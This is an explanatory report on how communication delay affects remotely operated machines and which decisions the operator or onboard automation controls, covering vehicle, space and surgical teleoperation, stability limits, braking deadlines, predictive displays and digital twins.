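# Who is in control when AI compensates for delay in remotely operated systems

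## Remote operation, delay and what "control" means

Teleoperation means operating a machine at a distance over a communication link. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) traces it to the nuclear laboratories of the 1940s and 1950s, where Raymond Goertz built mechanical arms so that people could handle radioactive material from behind a shielded wall. Gears and cables joined the operator's arm to the machine's so that the two moved together. Electrical links later let operators work from much farther away. In 2001 a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. People now also remotely drive cars, fly aircraft and operate robot arms in orbit.

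An electronic link adds delay, so the operator sees the remote scene as it was a moment ago, and the machine receives each command a moment after the operator gives it. Engineers have dealt with this for sixty years by automating some of the machine's work, and AI has expanded what that automation can do. Software can now predict what the operator would see without the delay, correct the operator's commands or blend them with its own, or run the machine alone until the next command arrives. The operator still sits at the controls in all of these arrangements, but that does not show how much the operator controls.

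### Once round the loop

When someone drives a car from a desk, for example, a camera on the car films the road, a computer compresses the video, and a mobile network carries it to the operator's screen. The operator looks, decides and turns a steering wheel. The network carries that command to the car, where an actuator (the part that turns a signal into movement) steers the wheels. The camera films the result, and the loop repeats. When the loop is slow, operators overshoot, stop to wait for the picture, and steer back the other way, as *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes.

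Round-trip delay is the time from an event at the remote site until a command responding to it arrives there, excluding the operator's reaction time. It consists of the time the event takes to appear on the operator's screen and the time the operator's input takes to reach the machine.

In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) timed both parts on a real car in Luxembourg. They fixed motion sensors to the operator's steering wheel and the car's, put a small light in front of the car's camera, and put a light sensor on the operator's screen. Then they turned the operator's wheel more than a hundred times on each of two commercial networks. The average times on the 5G network were roughly as follows.

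| Stage | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Camera | 120 |
| Video processing in the car | 39 |
| Network, car to operator | 15 |
| Video processing at the desk | 10 |
| Screen | 8 |
| Reading the operator's steering wheel | 5 |
| Command processing at both ends | 20 |
| Network, operator to car | 10 |
| Car's steering mechanism | 270 |

The total delay is about half a second, of which the network contributes only about 25 milliseconds. The median total was 516 milliseconds on 4G and 498 on 5G, so the newer network made little difference. The car was parked throughout, and Provost and colleagues estimated the camera and steering delays by subtracting everything else. A car with quicker steering would give a different total.

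The table also shows why a quoted delay means little unless the reader knows where the measurement starts and ends. Most earlier studies timed only the path from camera to screen, which takes 193 milliseconds in this car. Round-trip delay, as defined above, ends when the command reaches the car's steering controller, at about 230 milliseconds. The car then needs another 270 milliseconds to carry out the command.

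Delay also varies, which is called jitter. Networks divide messages into small units called packets, and packet loss is the failure of some of them to arrive. *Teleoperated Haircutting with Delay Compensation and Passivity-Based Control for Unilateral Internet Teleoperation* (2026) describes a robot that cut hair over an ordinary internet connection. Half the packets arrived within 55 milliseconds and 95 percent within 135, but the slowest took 2.3 seconds. A few very late packets pulled the average up to 101 milliseconds, nearly twice the median. The robot's controller always used the packet it had received most recently, which kept the delay it effectively faced below 550 milliseconds. Judging such a system therefore requires knowing the worst delays as well as the average. In the simulated trials of *TEAR* (2026), longer delay mostly slowed the work, while severe packet loss could leave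 the robot acting on stale or incomplete commands.

*A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* (Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya, 2020) reports delays in remote operation from a few milliseconds to many minutes. Distance explains only part of this range. *Sensory manipulation as a countermeasure to robot teleoperation delays* gives at least 500 milliseconds for work in low Earth orbit, and normally 5 to 10 seconds in Earth orbit when the signal passes through several stations. Yet the German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran a robot arm outside the International Space Station from 2004 to 2010 with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, because it had a direct radio link to the station, a shortcut that does not exist for Mars.

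### From direct control to supervision

There are four ways to divide the work between the operator and the onboard system. The onboard system is the automation at or near the remote machine, and it senses and acts without the link's delay.

In direct control, the operator commands each motion and the machine carries it out. Goertz's cable-driven arms are the clearest example, because they had no mechanism for doing anything else.

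In shared control, the operator and the onboard system act on the machine at the same time, and a rule combines their commands. For example, a remote driver steers while a controller on the car checks each command and overrides any that would cause a collision or take the car off the road. The *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) treats this as a remedy for the weaknesses of direct control.

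In traded control, the operator and the software take turns, and each has sole command during its turn. *Shared and Traded Telerobotic Visual Control* describes a robot arm that must keep a camera on a target. In the traded mode, control passes between the operator, who uses a joystick, and tracking software that can do the task alone. The arm also had a shared mode, in which the operator commanded some directions of movement while the software commanded the others.

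In supervisory control, the operator sets goals or plans, and the onboard system works out and executes the motions. For example, the operator of a Mars rover defines where a movement should end, and the rover uses its own sensors to get there.

Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues found in *Shared Control/Autonomy* that early researchers classed both shared and traded control as kinds of supervisory control, and that "shared control" and "shared autonomy" have overlapped from the start. A manufacturer's label is therefore weak evidence of how its system divides work between the operator and the machine. One system can also offer several arrangements. In a 2025 experiment, an astronaut on the space station could let robots on the ground work by themselves or control their movements directly (DLR, 2025).

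Delay is a large part of why designers moved from direct control toward supervision. Sheridan recalls in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that laboratory experiments had shown the trouble with delayed control by 1965. He and William Ferrell proposed supervisory control two years later to get around it. If the fast part of the control loop closes at the remote site, the link only has to carry goals and reports, which can tolerate delay. Hagenow and colleagues add that in early space robotics, delay and a poor view ruled out more direct methods, while the robots of the time were not reliable enough to work alone.

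Sheridan notes that supervisory control helped even over a link with no delay, because a machine can react faster than a person when it is about to hit something or drop what it is holding. Control can also return to the operator when the delay is short. DLR's arm on the space station, with its 20-millisecond link, gave the operator direct control and a sense of touch. An earlier German experiment aboard the Space Shuttle in 1993 had a round trip of 6 to 7 seconds, and Niemeyer and colleagues report that feeding forces back to the operator's hand was not feasible there.

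### Four meanings of "control"

With Goertz's arms, one person did everything that the word "control" covers. That person decided what to pick up, made each movement, could stop at any instant, and had to explain a spill. Automation can pull these apart, and an argument about who controls a machine often turns out to be two people using the word for different things. At least four need separating:

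- choosing the goal, or what the machine is trying to achieve;
- choosing the motion, or the path, speed and force with which it gets there;
- being able to stop the machine, which requires that the stop command arrive while stopping still helps;
- answering for the result, to an employer, a regulator, a court or the person harmed.

Two drives on Mars show how control can be divided between people and AI. On December 8 and 10, 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover covered 210 and 246 meters along routes that an AI model had planned. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages the rover's operations for NASA, set the goal of finding a path through a field of rocks.

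The AI model Claude, the engineers and the rover's own software all helped determine the route. Claude used orbital images and slope data to place the waypoints, then wrote them as rover commands. *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that the engineers tested those commands in a simulation of the rover and then made a few changes. Ground-level images, which Claude had not had, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. Between waypoints, the rover's navigation software steered around obstacles. It acted independently enough that the rover's planners use an animation afterward to understand why it took one path over another, according to NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*.

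A signal between Earth and Mars takes about twenty minutes each way. An engineer who saw a wheel begin to sink would have been seeing what happened twenty minutes earlier, and a stop command would have taken another twenty minutes to arrive. Only the rover itself could have stopped sooner. JPL would still have had to answer to NASA if the rover got stuck, as the Mars rover Spirit did in 2009, when it drove into a sand trap and never got out.

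Accounts of the drive differ on how much control humans had. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", while Anthropic says drivers revised it. The two accounts are compatible if the first refers to drafting the route and the second to approving it, but each alone gives a different impression of the human role.

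### In the loop and on the loop

Public debate usually reduces all this to two phrases. A human is *in the loop* if a person must act before the system does, and *on the loop* if the system acts without waiting while a person watches and may intervene.

US defense policy uses both phrases for weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes a supervised, or "on the loop", weapon as one whose operators can monitor and halt its attack on a target. An "in the loop" weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected, and an earlier edition, *Defense Primer* (2023), includes "fire and forget" missiles in this class. The operator of such a missile chooses the goal, but the missile's guidance system determines its motion, and the definition does not require that anyone be able to call it back. "In the loop" therefore sounds like the stronger guarantee but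 covers only one of the four meanings of control, choosing the goal.

Perseverance's engineers were in the loop in the same limited way. The rover could not start the drive until they sent it the planned route. During the drive they were not on the loop in any useful sense, because they could neither watch events as they happened nor intervene in time. Anyone who claims there is a "human in the loop" has to say which decision the human makes, and when. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed fuller tests for what they call "meaningful human control".

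### What changes when software hides the delay

When people operate machines on Mars, the delay is obvious and engineers plan around it. It is harder to tell who is in control when the delay is between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, because software can hide it. Suppose a remote driver turns the wheel, the picture responds at once and the car holds its lane. The driver would find this hard to distinguish from direct control over a very fast link. But the picture may be a computed estimate of the car's current position, and a correction the driver didn't make may be keeping the car in its lane.

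Niemeyer and colleagues describe a similar proposal for surgery, which hides a heartbeat rather than a delay. The robot senses the motion of the beating heart and adds it to the surgeon's commands, so that the surgeon can operate as if the heart were still. This helps the surgeon, but it also means that some of the instrument's movements no longer come from the surgeon, who has little reason to think about this when the interface works well.

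Of the four meanings of control, the choice of motion is the most likely to shift when software hides the delay, perhaps without anyone noticing, because the software acts on the motion. The ability to stop the machine needs just as much scrutiny. A prediction can make the screen look current, but it cannot make a stop command travel any faster, and an operator who no longer feels the delay may forget to allow for it. The goal and the duty to answer will often stay with the operator on paper, so a person can end up answering for motions that someone or something else chose. The judgment of who is in control depends on authority, meaning the power to determine what the machine does at a given moment, whoever nominally holds it.

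Six checks help determine who has authority over a decision. They are best made in order, because failing an early one can settle the question for that decision.

1. Time: can the operator's response reach the machine while it can still change the outcome?
2. Screen: does the operator see a delayed picture or an estimate, and how wrong can the estimate be?
3. Command: does the machine execute what the operator commanded, or a mixture?
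4. Handover: when does the onboard system act alone, and who or what decides that its turn has begun or ended?
5. Measured share: how much of what the machine did, in recorded operation, came from the operator?
6. Ability to overrule: would the operator notice a wrong action by the onboard system, and could the operator reverse it before the harm was done?

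## Which decisions the operator can still make in time

An operator has authority over a decision only if their response can reach the machine before the decision deadline, the latest moment at which a response still changes the outcome. The time check adds the time for the event to reach the screen, the operator's reaction time, and the time for the command to travel back, then compares the total with the time available before the deadline. The result can differ between decisions, even for the same operator on the same link.

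### Moving and waiting

*Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which people grasped a small block with a simple remote hand that moved in two directions, at delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. They managed the task at every delay but took longer as the delay grew. Before the experiment, some engineers had supposed that delay would make remote manipulation impossible, according to *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1966). *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965), a follow-up with simple and complex tasks, found that most operators, without prompting, made a move, stopped until the picture caught up, and moved again.

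This "move-and-wait" strategy makes the cost of delay predictable. Roughly,

time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

The operator's reaction time here is about 0.2 seconds, because they are only waiting for a familiar picture to settle. With a delay of 3.2 seconds, a task that takes 5 seconds without delay and needs eight waits would take about 32 seconds.

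Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested whether the relation held for a more capable arm, which copied the movements of the operator's arm and hand. He ran videotape between two recorders to delay the picture by 3.5 seconds. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate with a hole over a peg. They did 360 trials, half with the delay. All three moved and then waited, although nobody had told them to. Tasks took about ten times as long with the delay, and completion time rose in an almost straight line with the number of waits.

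The delay hindered precise work most. Without it, the size of the hole in the plate made little difference to how long the students took to position the plate, but with it, the smaller hole was significantly harder. The students' hands also drifted during the waits, partly because of their breathing, so Black recommended a brake to hold the controls still.

Moving and waiting keeps the operator in full command of each motion, but it depends on a scene that stays still during each wait, as blocks and pegs do. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* describes what happens when the operator cannot set the pace. Twelve people guided the tip of a robot arm through a course of gates, with added delays of up to 2.5 seconds. With delays beyond about 1.5 seconds, they began to move and pause, which took longer but preserved their accuracy. When the experimenters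 then imposed a 90-second limit and signaled when to pass each gate, errors kept growing with the delay and some people did not finish.

When a decision has a deadline, it helps to count how many times the operator can see the result of a move before time runs out. With a delay of 3.5 seconds and 10 seconds to act, the operator can see the results of two moves. If the job needs five corrections, even a skilled operator will not finish in time.

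### Why continuous control fails

Suppose the operator steers continuously instead of waiting. The vehicle drifts left, and the operator steers right. The vehicle begins to come back, but the screen still shows it on the left, so the operator keeps steering right and the vehicle crosses the lane. The same thing then happens in the other direction. Whether these swings die out or grow depends on the delay and on how quickly the operator tries to correct errors.

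*A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (Tohidi and Yildiz, 2020) builds on Duane McRuer's finding that human pilots adapt to whatever they are controlling, so they handle a sluggish aircraft differently from a lively one. Near the rate at which the pilot makes corrections, pilot and aircraft together behave much like an integrator with a delay, which gives control engineers a simple model of the two. An integrator accumulates its input over time, as position accumulates from speed.

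In such a loop, the machine moves back at a speed proportional to the error. The constant of proportionality is the crossover frequency, ω, in radians per second. If ω is 2, an error of 10 centimeters produces a correction at 20 centimeters per second.

Now imagine the machine swinging from side to side at this frequency. A correction that lags by half a cycle, or π radians, pushes the machine the way it is already going and feeds the swing. The integrator alone causes a lag of a quarter of a cycle, or π/2. A delay of T seconds adds a lag of ωT. What remains before the corrections start to feed the swing is the phase margin:

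phase margin = π − π/2 − ωT = π/2 − ωT

Once the phase margin falls to zero, the swings no longer die out, and any more delay makes them grow. Stable control therefore requires ω to stay below π/(2T), where T is the delay around the whole loop, including both the link's round-trip delay and the time the operator needs to see and move. In the MIT lecture notes *Recitation 11*, Frazzoli (2010) gives the general rule that a delay reduces the phase margin by ωT, whatever the rest of the loop looks like. A designer would also keep some margin in reserve, and reserving 45 degrees, or π/4, halves the permitted ω.

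| Total delay T (seconds) | Highest stable ω (rad/s) | Highest ω with a 45-degree margin (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3.5 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

People normally correct errors faster than many of these limits allow. Tohidi and Yildiz fitted curves to McRuer's measurements and obtained an ω of 4.3 or slightly more for a machine that acts as an integrator. At that pace, control would become unstable at a total delay of about 0.37 seconds, including the operator's own delay. At half a second, the operator would have to slow corrections to a little over a third of the usual pace to keep the 45-degree margin. At 3.5 seconds, even a perfectly steady operator would need several seconds to remove most of an error, so moving and waiting is no worse.

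The formula is only a guide, because it assumes a constant delay and an operator who responds in proportion to the error. A machine whose controls set its acceleration is harder to control, because it adds a further lag that the operator has to offset by anticipating the machine's motion.

Measured behavior roughly fits the model. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, and delayed their commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. As the delay grew, the participants slowed down but still strayed farther from the route. The first 100-millisecond increase that significantly reduced both speed and accuracy was from 200 to 300 milliseconds. Their brain activity changed at a shorter delay, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in a pattern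 that other research associates with higher mental workload. So an operator may be working harder to compensate for a delay before it affects the robot's path.

Chen and colleagues suggest a maximum allowable delay of 400 milliseconds, partly because speed and brain activity did not change significantly between 400 and 500 milliseconds. This is weak evidence for a safety limit, because a real difference could easily go undetected with ten participants, and following a known route is a different task from reacting to something unexpected.

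### A braking deadline, worked through

Surprises are where the deadline matters most. Take a remotely driven vehicle traveling at 10 meters per second (36 kilometers per hour) that can brake at 5 meters per second squared. An obstacle comes into the camera's view. The picture takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes 1.0 seconds to recognize the hazard and brake, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to get back. These are round numbers for illustration. With v for speed, t for total response time and a for braking,

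stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

The operator's response takes 1.3 seconds, during which the vehicle covers 13 meters. Braking takes another 10 meters, so the vehicle stops after 23 meters. An onboard system that reacts in 0.2 seconds stops it after 12 meters.

The operator can stop the vehicle in time if the obstacle first becomes visible more than 23 meters ahead. Between 12 and 23 meters, only the onboard system can prevent the collision, so the decision is the system's alone, even if the operator has a foot over the brake. At less than 12 meters, neither can stop the vehicle in time.

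That band is 11 meters wide, which is the speed multiplied by the difference between the two response times. Doubling the speed doubles the width to 22 meters. Better brakes would not change the width, because they would shorten both stopping distances equally. A slow actuator doesn't change it either, because it delays the operator's braking and the onboard system's by the same amount.

Whether a command arrives in time also depends on the outcome it is meant to achieve. If the obstacle appears 20 meters ahead and braking takes 10 meters, the brakes must come on within 1.0 seconds to prevent a collision. The operator's command arrives 0.3 seconds too late, but it still cuts the speed at impact from 10 meters per second to about 5.5, which could matter a great deal to a pedestrian. If the obstacle appears 12.5 meters ahead, the operator can neither prevent the collision nor reduce the impact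 speed, because the vehicle reaches the obstacle before the command reaches the vehicle.

On the same drive, a truck blocking the lane might be visible from 60 meters away. The operator would then have 5 seconds to decide whether to stop, wait or go around before braking has to begin. The operator would therefore control how the vehicle responds to the truck, but not how it responds to a pedestrian who steps out 15 meters ahead.

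Suppose a brief slowdown in the link adds 0.4 seconds of delay. The vehicle travels another 4 meters before it brakes, so the operator's stopping distance rises from 23 meters to 27. The operator can usually avoid an obstacle that appears at 25 meters, but will hit it if it appears during the slowdown. An engineer who works with the average delay will always count that obstacle as the operator's responsibility. The average determines how the vehicle feels to drive, but the slowest few percent of messages matter more because they limit which hazards the operator can be relied on to handle.

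Delay is best measured as the age of the newest information at each end, because a late message does no harm if a newer one has already arrived. For the haircutting robot, newer packets kept the effective delay below 550 milliseconds even though one packet took 2.3 seconds. A vehicle moving at 10 meters per second would travel 5.5 meters in 550 milliseconds and 23 meters in 2.3 seconds.

### What it costs to keep the operator in charge

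Slowing down is the simplest remedy. In the braking example, an operator who drives at 6.2 meters per second instead of 10 can stop within 12 meters, the distance the onboard system needs at the higher speed, but the journey takes 60 percent longer. At the lower speed the onboard system could stop in about 5 meters, so there is still a band of distances in which only it can stop in time. That band shrinks from 11 meters to 7 and moves closer to the vehicle, so fewer hazards fall within it.

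For work with the hands, the equivalent is motion scaling, which makes the remote tool move only a fraction of the distance the operator's hand moves. At a scale of 0.2, moving the hand 10 millimeters moves the tool 2 millimeters. This lowers ω in the stability limit. If the hand moves as before, halving the scale halves the speed of every correction, and the loop tolerates twice the delay. *Motion Scaling Solutions for Improved Performance in High Delay Surgical Teleoperation (2019)* reports that scaling reduced errors but made tasks take longer.

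Lim, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery*, looked for the best scale at each delay. Ten people with no experience of remote surgery used a computer mouse to move an instrument drawn on a screen from target to target. They did 24 trials at each combination of four delays (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 seconds) and six scales from 0.1 to 1.0. At the smaller scales they had to use a clutch, which disconnected the mouse from the instrument so that they could move the mouse back to a comfortable position before reconnecting it.

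With any delay, scales of 0.4 and below reduced error, which Lim and colleagues measured as distance from the target's center plus overshoot. The smallest scales also slowed people down, except at a delay of 0.75 seconds, where overshooting at full scale probably wasted as much time as small movements did. The best scale generally fell as the delay rose, but it differed from person to person. It also depended on how heavily the score weighted safety against speed. Whoever is responsible for the task has to choose that weighting, since no experiment can settle it.

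A second experiment used a real surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit. Participants picked up small objects, passed them from one robot hand to the other and placed them on pegs, at delays of 0.2 and 0.5 seconds and scales from 0.1 to 0.4. About ten people took part, judging by the number of trials analyzed. At smaller scales, they again worked more slowly and put less force on the pegboard and the robot's arms. But delay had no detectable effect on force (p = 0.41), and neither did the interaction between delay and scale (p = 0.32). The experiment therefore supports the claim that smaller scales reduce force, but it is weaker evidence that they compensate for delay. The evidence for that comes mostly from the mouse study.

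Scaling also slows urgent movements as much as careless ones, a drawback that a test of accuracy won't measure. To pull a tool 50 millimeters clear at a scale of 0.2, the operator has to move their hand 250 millimeters, perhaps pausing to use the clutch. The operator still has direct control, because the tool moves only when they do. If software changes the scale as the delay changes, which Lim and colleagues think could be useful, the operator still chooses the direction of every movement but no longer fully chooses its speed.

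A third option is to speed up the messages by having the network send the vehicle's video and commands ahead of other users' traffic when it is busy. This mainly helps the slowest messages, which are the ones that matter for the deadline. It also delays other users' traffic, and the operator depends on the network company to provide priority everywhere the vehicle goes. Priority doesn't help where there is no signal, and it doesn't reduce the delay in the camera, the screen or the person.

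### What networks deliver and what people limit

Varga and Haidegger (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks* that the network is no longer the main obstacle for most remote operation. They cite earlier literature that gives typical delays of over 300 milliseconds for 3G, 50 to 150 for 4G and 10 to 50 for 5G, and expects less than 2 milliseconds for 6G. The car in Luxembourg fits the 5G range, and most of its delay came from the camera and the steering mechanism.

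These ranges describe favorable conditions, and Varga and Haidegger acknowledge that delays vary greatly around the world with load and infrastructure. For remote driving, they still list tail latency, the delay of the slowest messages, as a main bottleneck alongside the driver's awareness of the situation. This limits their argument considerably, because a network can meet the requirement nearly all the time and still fail when a hazard appears.

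Varga and Haidegger's own experiment had only five participants, who guided a loop along a bent wire with a surgical robot. Performance varied strongly with experience even though the round-trip delay was below 20 milliseconds. Force feedback generally helped the experienced operators but gave the novices more to think about. Varga and Haidegger present the experiment as a qualitative illustration, and it cannot show how much people contribute to the difficulty of remote operation in general.

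The braking example shows this better for emergencies. If the link had no delay, the operator would see the obstacle at once and the command would arrive instantly, but the operator would still need 1.0 seconds to react. The vehicle would stop after 20 meters instead of 23, while the onboard system would still stop it after 12. Removing the delay would therefore close 3 meters of the 11-meter gap between the operator and the onboard system, leaving 8. If the operator had looked away and took 1.5 seconds to react, the stopping distance would grow by 5 meters, more than the 3 saved by removing the delay.

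Continuous steering is different because the operator is already watching the scene and needs much less than a second to respond, so the link accounts for a larger share of the total delay. Cutting the total from 500 milliseconds to 300 raises the highest stable ω from 3.1 to 5.2, which is enough for a person to steer at a normal pace, though with little margin. Faster cameras and networks can therefore return much of the control of motion to the operator, but the decision to brake for a sudden obstacle stays with whatever can react in a fraction of a second.

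## When the operator's screen shows a prediction

Even an operator who can respond in time is responding to what the screen shows. A predictive display overlays or replaces the delayed video with an estimate of the scene as it is now or soon will be. The screen check has to establish which parts of the picture are estimates, where those estimates come from and how wrong they can be.

### Acting on a model and correcting it late

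Predictive displays use the same logic as a controller that Otto Smith proposed in 1957 for industrial processes with long delays. MathWorks' *Control of Processes with Long Dead Time* compares the problem to a shower that is slow to change temperature. An impatient person keeps turning the knob and gets scalding water, then freezing water. Someone who knows what temperature each setting produces can pick the right one at once and wait.

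The Smith predictor puts that knowledge into a model of the machine:

1. The model receives the same commands as the machine but responds without the delay.
2. The operator, or an automatic controller, acts on the model's output.
3. When a measurement of the machine arrives, a computer compares it with the model's output for the same moment.
4. The computer adds the difference to the model's current output, so that old errors don't build up.

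corrected estimate = model now + (late measurement − model at the time of that measurement)

Suppose an operator commands a robot arm to move at 10 centimeters per second and sees its position 1 second late. The arm's cables stretch, so it actually moves at 9 centimeters per second. After 3 seconds, the model puts the arm at 30 centimeters. The latest measurement shows the arm at 18 centimeters at the 2-second mark, where the model had put it at 20. The corrected estimate is 30 + (18 − 20) = 28 centimeters, but the arm is actually at 27. The correction removes the error from the first two seconds but not the centimeter that built up during the third.

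That one-centimeter error remains as long as the arm keeps moving, because it equals the speed error multiplied by the delay. The textbook chapter *Predictive Control* derives a similar result for machines whose commands set a speed. A steady push that the model leaves out causes a lasting position error, even with a controller that would normally eliminate such errors.

A good model greatly improves continuous control. The operator's corrections run through the model, so the link's delay no longer affects the stability limit. If the total delay is 0.5 seconds and the link accounts for 0.3 seconds of it, a perfect model raises the highest stable ω from 3.1 to 7.9 radians per second.

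If something unexpectedly knocks the arm 5 centimeters sideways, the estimate is 5 centimeters wrong until a measurement arrives a second later. According to *Predictive Control*, the machine responds for one full delay after a disturbance exactly as it would with no controller. MathWorks notes that perfect correction would require a "negative delay", which nobody can build.

The model's delay can also be wrong. *Predictive Control* gives the example of a process with a time constant of 1 second and a controller tuned to respond quickly. The loop becomes unstable if a 2-second delay changes by 27 percent or an 8-second delay changes by 7 percent. Both changes are a little over half a second, so a longer delay adds almost no tolerance for jitter. A person might notice the swings and slow down, which a fixed controller can't do.

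### Drawing the arm before it moves

In *The phantom robot*, space engineers Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1990) laid a computer-drawn model of the robot arm over the delayed camera picture on the operator's screen. The phantom moved as soon as the operator's hand did, and the real arm followed it across the screen after the delay. In *Graphics Simulation and Training Aids for Advanced Teleoperation*, Kim, Schenker and Bejczy expected signals to take 2 to 8 seconds to travel to a robot in low Earth orbit and back through several satellites and ground stations, so the phantom has to run about that far ahead of the camera picture.

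Only the arm's motion is predicted here, and it depends largely on the operator's own commands. Calibrating the camera lines up the phantom arm with the camera image, and the operator can check whether the real arm ends up where the phantom did. Some versions drew the phantom as a wire frame so that it wouldn't hide the real arm.

The method helped significantly in a simple tapping task when the arm moved freely, but Bejczy and colleagues thought that general three-dimensional tasks would need two views or a stereoscopic display. In *Advanced operator interface design with preview/predictive displays* (1993), Kim, Schenker and colleagues later used four camera views to control an arm at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center from JPL, and aligned a tool to within about 5 millimeters under a varying delay of up to several seconds. In 2019 a team applied the idea to a da Vinci surgical robot with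 a one-second delay, and ten participants moved a ring between pegs 19 percent faster, according to UC San Diego's *Overcoming Delays in Long-Distance Surgery*.

The phantom does not predict contact. Kim and colleagues recommended it for free motion in a nearly static scene. For contact and insertion, they relied on a controller that made the arm yield when it met resistance.

### Predicted touch

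Delayed force feedback tends to destabilize control, because the operator feels a push from a contact that may already be over. Model-mediated teleoperation avoids this by computing the force on the operator's side, from a model of the remote surface. *Stability and Transparency in Mixed Reality Bilateral Human Teleoperation* (2024) points out that the operator can then feel a contact before the remote machine has applied the force.

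Sensors at the remote site estimate how stiff the surface is and send updates to the model. In *Toward QoE-Driven Dynamic Control Scheme Switching for Time-Delayed Teleoperation Systems* (2017), the model began with a stiffness of 100 newtons per meter and changed smoothly as estimates arrived. The estimates varied widely at the start of each contact with a soft object, which could distort the operator's impression of its stiffness. Once the model had settled, a longer delay did little harm as long as the surroundings changed slowly.

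An error in the model's stiffness estimate produces a proportional error in the force the operator feels. If the operator presses 10 millimeters into a surface that the model treats as having a stiffness of 100 newtons per meter, they feel 1 newton. If the real stiffness is 300 newtons per meter, the robot is pressing with 3 newtons. The operator commands the movement but has no way to feel how hard the robot will press.

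A local model can supply images as well as touch. In *Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound*, Black, Tirindelli and colleagues (2025) recorded an ultrasound sweep beforehand and cut new slices from it as the operator moved the probe. In tests with 15 volunteers, combining these images with a model of touch fully compensated for the effects of round-trip delays of up to one second on effort and completion time, while a model of touch alone did not. Because the preview comes from the earlier sweep, anything that has since moved inside the patient will appear in the wrong place until the delayed image arrives.

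### Digital twins in surgery

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a real system, updated with incoming data to match it. Twins differ greatly in how much they copy. Some contain only the instruments, while others also include the objects the instruments handle.

Wang, Barragan and colleagues (2024), in *A Digital Twin for Telesurgery under Intermittent Communication*, used a digital twin to let operators keep working when the connection dropped. Eight engineering students moved pegs on a board with a da Vinci robot while the connection failed for about 0.8 seconds after every 3.2 seconds of normal operation. In one condition, the controls locked during each break. In the other, the picture froze, but the students kept working with virtual instruments drawn over it. When the connection returned, the robot replayed their stored movements at double speed.

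The twin cut the average completion time from 178.6 to 137.0 seconds, although two of the eight students gained almost nothing. Differences in reported workload were not statistically significant. The twin predicted less than a second ahead, and the setting was easy because the board stayed still and the custom-made pegs encouraged students to grip them in the same place each time. Wang and colleagues designed the replay for short breaks and relatively static scenes. If a peg had fallen during a break, the robot would have reached for the peg's old position at twice the speed the student had chosen.

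*Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) addressed steady delay instead. Surgeons in Weihai, China, controlled a robot 209 kilometers away in Qingdao. Software blended virtual instruments into the delayed video from inside the body, and these instruments responded to the surgeon's movements almost immediately. The team set the communication delay at 5, 300, 600 or 900 milliseconds, on top of about 150 milliseconds in the robot system.

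Three experienced surgeons each did a peg-transfer task three times in every condition. The last two columns give the average share of the task they finished within 150 seconds.

| Communication delay | Time without twin | Time with twin | Finished without twin | Finished with twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 127 s | 125 s | 100% | 100% |
| 300 ms | 148 s | 142 s | 93% | 96% |
| 600 ms | 202 s | 189 s | 68% | 72% |
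| 900 ms | 280 s | 242 s | 36% | 50% |

The twin helped most at the longest delay, where it also reduced reported workload by 27 percent. The instruments moved no faster on average but took a shorter path, which suggests that the surgeons made fewer unnecessary movements. Even so, the twin removed only about a quarter of the time that the delay had added, and the task still took almost twice as long at 900 milliseconds with the twin as at 5 milliseconds without it.

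One surgeon also stitched pig kidneys. At a 900-millisecond delay, tissue tore at 7 of 15 stitches without the twin and 3 of 15 with it. With so few stitches, chance alone would produce a difference at least that big about one time in four, so the apparently large safety benefit may not be real.

Three patients then had a kidney removed without complications at a communication delay of 300 milliseconds. One surgeon performed all three operations with the twin switched on, and an experienced assistant stood ready to take over. Because there was no comparison group, the operations show that remote surgery with the twin is feasible, but not whether the twin made it safer.

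Yuan and colleagues also measured how far the virtual instruments were from the real ones. The error was at most 2 millimeters within 4 centimeters of the calibration point but reached 7.8 millimeters farther out, because the twin treats the instruments as rigid while real ones bend and their cables stretch. The surgeon corrects this by recalibrating after each camera movement.

These measurements describe arms at rest. During motion, the virtual instrument is supposed to lead the real one, by roughly 10 millimeters at the average speed in the 900-millisecond peg trials. A surgeon who sees a gap of that size can't tell how much of it comes from delay and how much from error until the instrument stops and the video catches up.

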